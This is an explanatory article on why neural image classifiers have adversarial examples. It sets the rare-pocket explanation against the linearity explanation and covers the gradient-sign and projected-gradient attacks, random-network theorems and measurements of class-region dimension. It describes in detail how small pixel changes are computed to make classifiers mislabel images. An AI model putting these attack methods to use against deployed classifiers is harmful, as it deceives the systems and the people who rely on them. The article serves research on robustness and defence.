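# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: the size of adversarial regions and the competing explanations

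## What adversarial examples are and what a large region of them means

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while its true class stays the same. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a small change to the pixel values of each. The changed pictures look the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. They also tried other networks, and for every image they tested, they found a change that worked.

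Researchers have tried for more than a decade to remove this weakness, without success. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each image slightly. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Part of the dispute is whether the inputs that fool a network are rare accidents or fill large regions of the space of possible images. Correct calculations can support both answers, because "large" has several meanings in a space with thousands of dimensions.

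### A classifier as a map of pixel space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1, the picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Networks commonly take in 150,528 numbers per picture from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

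A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every point of this cube. A neural network computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the highest score decides the label. The set of all points with the same label is that class's decision region. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) defines the region of class j as every x for which f_j(x) is strictly greater than all the other scores. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie, a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Nearly every point of the cube looks like television static to a person, but it still falls into the region of some class because an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these".

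A norm measures the size of an alteration δ, which is a list of 3,072 changes added to the image x. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm an attacker may use. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets every value move by up to eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this kind of storage to argue for the L-infinity norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that a sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than one level, since rounding removes it.

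Perturbation sizes in the two norms can't be compared directly. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

An untargeted attack succeeds if x + δ gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gets the label the attacker chose, such as "ostrich". The formulas leave out the requirement that the true class stay the same, and nobody checks it for each image. Instead, researchers pick a budget small enough that they can safely assume it holds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, for random noise as well as for attacks.

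### Finding adversarial examples and counting failures

Many of the measurements in this field rely on projected gradient descent, an attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in detail in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attack tries to raise the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores fit the true label less well. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. In the L-infinity version, the attack moves every value a small step in that direction. If the total change now exceeds the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection". Then it computes a new gradient and repeats. Taking a single step the size of the full budget gives the fast gradient sign method. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial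 Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with five restarts.

This search may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Attacks that use only gradients are therefore unlikely to do much better, though a rare and much higher peak could still exist.

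Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly however an attacker perturbs them within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation within the budget, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues use AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and point out that the resulting figure is an upper bound because a better attack might break more images. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in their study scores 71.07% at a budget of 8/255. The leading way to reach such scores is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated against its current state.

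### Why a single adversarial example implies a region

Suppose a network gives an altered picture of a cat a score of 7 for "truck" and 6 for "cat". The scores are continuous functions of the pixels, so a small enough further change in any direction leaves "truck" with the higher score. If the gap between the two scores can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, and no third class is close, then every point less than 1/L away is also misclassified as "truck". The same reasoning applies to any misclassified point that is not exactly on the boundary. In topological terms, decision regions are open sets, which Nguyen and colleagues derive from the continuity of the network and the strict inequality in the definition.

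So each adversarial example belongs to an adversarial region, a connected set of misclassified inputs near a correctly classified one. This conclusion requires few assumptions, but the neighbourhood it guarantees could be tiny. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart, so a ball with a smaller radius centred on one of them contains no other 8-bit image. The disagreement is about how far these regions extend.

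An adversarial region is the part of another class's decision region that comes near the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths that stay inside a single region of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In one test, they paired ordinary images with images that an attack had pushed into the same class, and they found a continuous path for all 1,000 pairs. They checked only sampled points along each path, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the paths never leave the region. It suggests that the altered cat and the real trucks are in the same connected region of pixel space.

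Much of the literature uses the term "adversarial subspace" instead of "region", which can mislead. In linear algebra, a subspace is flat and extends forever, like a line or plane through the origin. Adversarial regions have thickness, and they can bend and come to an end. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, treat the two terms as synonyms for a connected region in which all points mislead the classifier in a similar way. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use "subspace" for the set of changes open to an attacker, and note that even this set is only sometimes flat. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image. A single flat set of directions around that gradient does not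 capture these well.

### Three ways to be large

**Share of volume** is the fraction of a larger set that the region occupies, or equivalently the chance that a uniformly random point of that set lands in the region. The larger set has to be named, because a region can take up half of the pixel cube and almost none of a small ball around a given photograph.

**Number of independent directions.** The dimension of an adversarial region is the number of independent directions in which one can move and stay inside it. Strictly, this number is the same for every region, because the regions are open and a small enough move in any of the 3,072 directions stays inside. The count is informative only if it limits the distance moved. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) therefore ask how many mutually perpendicular perturbations, each within a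 fixed length, fool the model when added to the same clean image. A high count does not imply a large volume. A ball of radius 0.1 extends in all 3,072 directions but fills almost none of the cube, and Tramèr and colleagues describe adversarial examples as filling a space of several dimensions that is a negligible fraction of all inputs. The restarts of projected gradient descent provide some further evidence of breadth, since they reached similar losses at widely separated places. The perturbations were close to perpendicular to one another, and on the line between two of them the loss dipped but stayed well above that of a random point.

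**Closeness to typical inputs** is the distance from an ordinary image to the nearest misclassified point. Ford and colleagues write it as d(x, E), where E is the error set, which contains every point the classifier gets wrong. Of the three measures, this one bears most directly on security, since an attack that can move an image by at most ε can succeed only if some error lies within that distance. The volume of the error set doesn't determine this distance. Errors could fill most of the cube and still be far from every photograph, or they could form slivers of almost no volume that pass close to every one.

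### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

These measures can give very different results even for a linear classifier, which adds up the pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and its two decision regions are half-spaces. Suppose the classifier takes 3,072 pixel values, and an image lies on the correct side of the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.5. Suppose also that everything across the boundary is an error, as it is for small perturbations of this image.

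By volume the error region is enormous. It is one side of a flat surface that cuts all of space in two, so it is roughly half of everything. (Its share of the pixel cube depends on where the surface passes, and is exactly half if it passes through the centre.)

A random perturbation of the image with length 5 is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, but only the part pointing straight at the boundary helps to cross it. The squared length, 25, is spread evenly on average over 3,072 perpendicular directions, so each gets 25/3072. The typical movement towards or away from the boundary is the square root of that, 5/√3072, or about 0.09. This is the standard deviation of the movement, which very nearly follows a bell curve around zero. Crossing the boundary takes a movement of 0.5, or 5.54 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. Finding a single error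 by testing random perturbations of this length would therefore take more than 60 million tries on average.

A step of length just over 0.5 straight towards the boundary always crosses it. If the weights all have the same magnitude, such a step changes each pixel value by 0.009, or a little over 2 on the 0 to 255 scale of an image file. The random perturbation that almost never crosses the boundary changes a typical pixel value by about 23 on the same scale.

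Random perturbations rarely cross the boundary because the space has so many dimensions. In three dimensions, with the same boundary and the same length of 5, a random perturbation would cross 45% of the time. The region is half of space and equally far from the image in both cases, but in 3,072 dimensions random sampling around the image almost never finds it. The region also extends without limit in every direction parallel to the boundary, so it is as large as a region can be when measured by the number of independent directions.

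Ford and colleagues use a linear classifier's error rate in random noise to calculate the distance from the original image to the nearest error. The distance is σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the error rate. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, while the noisy images lie about 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. So even an ordinary error rate in noise implies that there is an adversarial example very close to the original image.

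Near ordinary images, the flat-boundary example approximates real networks better than one might expect, even though their boundaries are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to change the classification, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their proof covers linear classifiers and boundaries that curve gently enough. Ford and colleagues measured networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the noise level that produces 1% errors, and found that most test images fell close to the linear prediction. The network that departed from it most had been adversarially trained, and its boundary was farther away than predicted. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the contrast between random and adversarial changes on handwritten digits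 with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable and the accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%.

None of this explains why training produces boundaries so close to ordinary images. There are at least six explanations, and several could be true together. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, and adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the inputs a network confidently assigns to any one class fill nearly all of input space, which puts every image close to every class. A more general argument from high-dimensional geometry is that, for many distributions of data, even a small error rate forces most inputs to lie near some error, whatever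 the classifier. Others think that networks base their decisions on features, or properties of the input, that do predict the class but that people do not use and a small perturbation can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue that when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features must share directions, so changing one disturbs the rest. Finally, natural images lie near a thin, low-dimensional set called the data manifold, so training may leave the boundary unconstrained in directions that lead away from the manifold.

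## Rare pockets or broad regions: the argument from linearity

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they instead minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The loss is small when the network assigns l a high probability, and the constant c sets the weight on the size of the change. They adjusted c until they had a small change that produced the wrong label. They minimised the function with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from a series of gradients.

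Szegedy and colleagues measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel. Across 64 pictures altered to fool AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 levels in an image file. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 defeated small networks with two hidden layers. Three linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, fell to 0% accuracy at 0.062, 0.10 and 0.14. The linear classifiers that needed larger changes also made more mistakes on ordinary digits. So a linear classifier could be as easy to fool as a network, though their explanation of adversarial examples did not build on this.

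### The case for pockets

They were puzzled that a network could get only about 1.6% of new digits wrong and still have an error right beside practically every digit. They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so one lies near virtually every test image. Elsewhere they described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets". They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

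*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier will almost surely make no errors on a random test set. Yet there are rational numbers, and therefore errors, arbitrarily close to every number in that set.

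A neural network's errors can't be arranged exactly like the rational numbers, because each error has a neighbourhood of errors, while a single rational number has no width. But we can give the rational numbers width by listing them in some order and surrounding the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, the third with one of length δ/8, and so on. The total length of these intervals is at most δ, which can be as small as we like, yet they still come arbitrarily close to every number. A finite network would have only finitely many pockets, but it only needs one within the perturbation budget of each natural image, not one near every point of the cube. Continuity alone therefore doesn't refute the pocket hypothesis.

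Two further observations favour the rare-pocket explanation. The first is that a deep network is flexible enough to have a very irregular decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a small change, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, these limits come to about 790,000, so they allow a small change in the input to cause a very large change in the output. They are only upper limits, however, and the paper warns that large ones do not prove that adversarial examples exist. The second observation is that random testing misses the errors. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) argues that even a small margin between the data and the decision boundary can prevent random sampling from revealing the weakness.

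"Rare yet nearby" therefore correctly describes what a random search finds. It does not establish the shape of the regions, because in thousands of dimensions a random search also rarely crosses a flat boundary that cuts space in half. The pocket hypothesis requires the errors to lie in many small, separate places, but it does not explain how they got there. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* asks why training would produce a decision rule as strange as the one in the rational-number example.

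### How thousands of small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues replied a year later that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular. Their argument starts with a single linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x holds the n pixel values and w holds the weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The term wᵢηᵢ is then largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives η = ε sign(w), and the score rises by

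w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

The table below shows the result for ε = 1/255, the smallest change an image file can store, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. The last column gives the typical size of the score itself, assuming the pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image.

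| Number of inputs | Change in score, signs matched to the weights | Typical change, random signs | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.28 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 5.90 | 0.015 | 1.94 |

The change in score grows with n when the signs match the weights, while the typical score and the effect of random signs grow only with √n. Moving every pixel by one level in the matching direction is invisible, but it shifts the score by about a fifth of its typical size at 784 inputs and by three times its typical size at 150,528. Smaller weights wouldn't help, since halving them halves the typical score as well as both effects. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", or hidden writing, because the classifier responds to whatever signal matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far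 stronger.

High dimension isn't enough by itself, though. Take a classifier that separates all-white images from all-black ones, with every weight equal to 0.01 and the threshold halfway between the two scores. A white image clears the threshold by 0.005n, and an attack lowers its score by at most 0.01εn. The attack needs ε = 0.5 to succeed, whether the image has ten pixels or ten million. Here the two classes differ strongly in every pixel, and the weights pick up that difference. The argument from linearity therefore needs a further premise, that the classifier owes its correct answers to a score that is small compared with what its weights could add up to. (*A Boundary Tilting Persepective* traces the weakness instead to a boundary that tilts towards the data.)

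Experiments can test whether real classifiers meet this premise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear method, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

### From linear scores to networks

A deep network isn't linear, but its designers try to keep it close to linear because that makes it easier to train. The most common building block, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, and engineers tune them to stay mostly in its straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that a network's loss J changes almost linearly over short distances:

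J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

η = ε sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which backpropagation computes in a single backward pass, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues solved an optimisation problem many times for each image. For logistic regression the method is exact, because no other perturbation within the L-infinity limit increases the loss more. For a network it works only as well as the linear approximation does, so its success rate is a test of the theory.

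On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method caused a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from a last step that turns scores into probabilities, to misclassify 99.9% of the test digits. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, but it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images at ε = 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values.

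Goodfellow and colleagues defend changing pixels by a quarter of the full brightness range on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly always either ink or blank paper, and people read the altered digits without trouble. The choice of norm matters, though. A change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of 7. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed a change of length 3.96 that turns an image into a true member of another class, and a random change of the same length that does not. The limit on each pixel protects the true class at ε = 0.25, since nobody can fully erase or draw a stroke within it. The root-mean-square change is also about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how close the nearest error is, but much better evidence that a direction computed at the original image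 still leads to errors far from it.

If linearity is to blame, a strongly non-linear model should react differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow network of radial basis functions, units that respond only to inputs near a stored centre. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits, so in effect it did not recognise them as any digit. The researchers could not turn this into a practical defence, because every deeper model they built with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack fitted even its training data badly. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

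### Why linearity makes the region broad

In the linear approximation, a perturbation η changes the loss by g·η, where g is the gradient, so it works if g·η exceeds some necessary amount t. The perturbations that work fill all of the space on one side of a flat surface, up to the maximum allowed perturbation size.

We can count the adversarial perturbations in a simple case. Suppose all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the attacker changes every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and the required increase t is half the largest the budget allows. If the attacker picks the wrong sign for a fraction p of the pixels, the increase drops to (1 − 2p) of its maximum, so the attack still works with wrong signs in up to a quarter of the pixels, or 768 of them. More than 10⁷⁴⁸ different perturbations meet this condition, but they are only about one in 10¹⁷⁶ of all possible sign patterns,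 so nobody would find one by guessing. Adversarial perturbations can therefore be both abundant, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, and rare, as Szegedy and colleagues describe, within a single connected region.

The neighbours of an adversarial example are usually adversarial too, for the same reason. Suppose the attacker gets every sign right and raises the loss by 2t, twice the necessary increase. A further change can undo the attack only if it lowers the loss by t. A change that opposes the gradient in every pixel would need a size of ε/2 per pixel to do that. A random change of ±ε in each pixel typically moves the loss by only 1/√3072 of the maximum increase, or about 2%, far less than the 50% needed.

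Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 back and forth along the direction of the gradient's signs and recorded a maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers held steady over a wide range of ε. Small pockets would have appeared as narrow intervals of error between stretches of correct answers. This test covered only one image and one direction, but Szegedy and colleagues tested many more images. They lengthened adversarial perturbations for three MNIST networks from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, and the longer versions still fooled the network they were made for in 100% of cases. If the original perturbations had only just reached tiny pockets, lengthening them would have moved the images past those pockets.

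A line through input space cannot show how wide an adversarial region is. In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the approach to two dimensions by mapping flat cross-sections of the space. In his lecture, Goodfellow contrasts cross-sections along adversarial directions with cross-sections along random ones, and concludes from the random ones that adversarial examples "are not noise". The linear argument predicts this contrast, because a plane that contains the gradient direction should cross the decision boundary a short distance from the input, while a plane spanned by two random directions runs almost parallel to the boundary. Ma and colleagues cite Warde-Farley and Goodfellow for the view that adversarial regions are contiguous and extend in several dimensions.

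Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the pocket hypothesis with noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large network for ImageNet. Then they added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level and checked how the classifier labeled the results. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before the images had all left the adversarial class. If the images had been isolated points, a little noise would have restored the correct label or produced a third one. Correctly classified originals kept their labels under even stronger noise.

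OverFeat's input has 146,523 dimensions, which limits what this experiment can show. Near a flat boundary, noise of the same length as the adversarial change moves the image towards the boundary by only about 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image that had overshot the boundary by 1% would therefore almost always keep its wrong label. The test rules out small round pockets, because noise longer than a ball's radius carries an image out of the ball in nearly every direction, but it doesn't rule out a wide region that is thin in the one direction the attack used. The lengthened perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues are evidence against thinness in that direction, although they used different networks.

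A further experiment asked whether adversarial examples come from accidents of individual training runs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. Errors peculiar to one network should fade in the average. But the group misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits aimed at the whole group, and 87.9% of digits aimed at just one member, both at ε = 0.25. The twelve networks must have been vulnerable in much the same directions, which is hard to square with pockets scattered at random. (Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models of different kinds often agree on the wrong label.)

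### Where the linear picture breaks down

If a network were exactly linear, no attack could beat the fast gradient sign method within its perturbation budget. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each would produce the same perturbation. Any advantage of a multi-step attack is therefore evidence of curvature.

Early results hint that searching in many steps has an advantage over taking a single step. After a single step at ε = 0.25, the maxout network still classified about 10.6% of the digits correctly, while the iterative search by Szegedy and colleagues fooled small MNIST networks on every digit with changes a quarter of that size. This comparison is rough because the networks and norms were different. Networks trained to withstand the single-step attack provide a much clearer comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such training brings some resistance to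 single steps, but Mądry and colleagues later found that the resulting networks still fail against attacks with many steps. The errors were still nearby after training, but the gradient at the original image no longer pointed toward them. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) call a theoretical explanation of this an open challenge in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

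This is a problem for linearity as a complete explanation, since adversarial examples can persist without the near-linear behaviour that was supposed to cause them. It gives little support to the pocket hypothesis, because a region with a curved boundary can be just as broad as one with a flat boundary. An attack that has to change direction a few times may still end in a broad region.

Curved boundaries don't guarantee robustness either. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves upper limits on robustness for linear classifiers and for quadratic ones, whose boundaries are curved. The limits depend on a measure of how well classifiers in each family can tell the classes apart. When that measure is small, no classifier in the family is robust, even if some are accurate. The paper concludes that the classifiers are too inflexible for the task, which is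 nearly the opposite of the idea that deep networks are so flexible that they create pockets of adversarial examples throughout the input space.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough hidden units can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. A linear model can't do that. Ordinary training doesn't push a deep network toward such a function, because it rewards correct answers on the training images but not on inputs a short distance away.

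### Networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test the linear argument is to study untrained networks. Several theorems concern networks that output one number and whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The sign of the output is the class, and an adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that flips this sign and is small compared with the input.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind for the L2 norm. In most ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. Following the gradient in small enough steps finds this perturbation. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so the weakness comes from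 the network rather than the data.

For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues removed the requirement that layers narrow and showed that a single gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example. Their proof scales the input to length √d, so a typical entry is about 1.

- The output f(x) is typically about 1 in size.
- The gradient of f at x has a length of about 1, so the output changes by about 1 for each unit of distance moved along it.
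- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of length about 1 in the direction that pushes the output toward zero is therefore enough to change its sign. This step is tiny compared with the input's length of √d. Up to a constant factor, it is 1.8% of that length when d is 3,072 and 0.26% when d is 150,528. The third property is the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had suspected, and Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as confirming it. The function does curve at larger scales, where it may be very complicated, but the attack doesn't have to move the input that far.

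Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to networks with any fixed number of layers. They make "nearly linear" precise by bounding the error of the linear approximation. When the input moves by u, the error is at most ‖u‖ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance. If this change is much smaller than the gradient over the distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, a step along the gradient flips the sign of f. They also found that when the number of layers grows as a power of the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, and a function that never changes sign has no adversarial examples.

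The multi-layer theorem, taken literally, covers no network that anyone could build, because its proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer and C = 1, any sizeable layer would need more than 10⁷⁸⁰ units to meet this condition. Such figures are common in proofs that don't optimize their constants, and the effect appears in much smaller networks. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, gradient steps flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

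All these results concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position of the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width also have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance than necessary and without a method for finding them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) shortened the distance and provided a method for a somewhat narrower class of networks. They showed that, for a fixed input, a single gradient step with a length of order ‖x‖/√d flips the output with a probability of at least 95%. This distance is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier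 takes a change of that order to flip. Their proof requires a constant number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next and a smooth activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and they conjecture that ReLU networks behave the same way.

These theorems show that high dimension and an ordinary architecture are enough to produce small adversarial perturbations, without flawed training data, overfitting or any learned quirk. A network starts out vulnerable, so part of the question is why training doesn't remove the vulnerability.

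These results on random networks cannot show that a trained network is vulnerable for the same reason. A random network has no right answers, so flipping its sign is not an error in the usual sense. More importantly, its output is small because its weights are unrelated to the input. The distance to the boundary is roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, and training could increase it by matching the weights to real differences between the classes, as in the classifier for black and white images. Part of Daniely and Schacham's proof applies to any network, trained or not, that meets certain conditions, including that the weight matrices preserve enough independent directions even when many units are switched off, and that the output for the image is at most ‖x‖ times √(ln d/d). Training may well violate the second of these conditions, because it pushes outputs away from zero.

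Bartlett and colleagues leave it open whether networks stay nearly linear during training, but Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on trained networks. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and learned to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST images, each scaled to a length of 28. For a random network, the theory predicts that the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of about 1. In the trained networks, gradient descent found one within a distance of a few units for most of the 1,000 images they attacked.

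## The argument that each class region fills nearly all of input space

The linear argument explains what happens a short distance from an image. Salvatore and colleagues make a broader claim, that the inputs a network confidently labels "cat" extend in so many dimensions of pixel space that every possible picture, even a square of static, is close to one of them.

They call the set of these inputs the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It contains every point x of the pixel cube at which the network gives class c a probability above some threshold p₀:

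{x in the cube : p(c | x) > p₀}.

For CIFAR-10 they use p₀ = 0.9. "Manifold" is a loose name, since the set, like any open region, has all 3,072 dimensions. They measure how evenly it spreads over those dimensions, and compare the set with photographs of the same class, which stand in for the inputs a person would confidently call a cat.

### Measuring the spread

Nobody can list the members of a perceptual manifold, so Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million samples by searching. Each search starts from an image whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1. It repeatedly moves the image along the gradient of the chosen class's log-probability, resetting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, until the class's probability exceeds the threshold.

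Their main measure is the participation ratio, which they compute from the covariance matrix of the samples. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of this matrix are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular axes, and

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally along all 3,072 axes.

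The other measure estimates a set's dimension, d, from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the chance of a ratio above 1.5 is 44% in two dimensions but only 0.03% in twenty. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and the estimates for networks were still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

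| Classifier and images | Total dimensions | PR, network | PR, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
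| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores how well an image fits a piece of text. Salvatore and colleagues define its perceptual manifold for a piece of text as every image that scores at least 0.6. The manifold for the gibberish prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had as many dimensions as the one for a real description such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like static. The threshold is odd, though, because it excludes most ordinary pictures of cats. With a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", real photographs score only about 0.3, and static scores about 0.25.

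Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy, and found that the participation ratio falls as robust accuracy rises. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The most robust networks averaged about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and for these classes the search turned static into recognisable animals. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same downward trend. They conclude that nobody will eliminate adversarial examples without reducing the dimension of these regions to that of human concepts.

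### From dimension to distance

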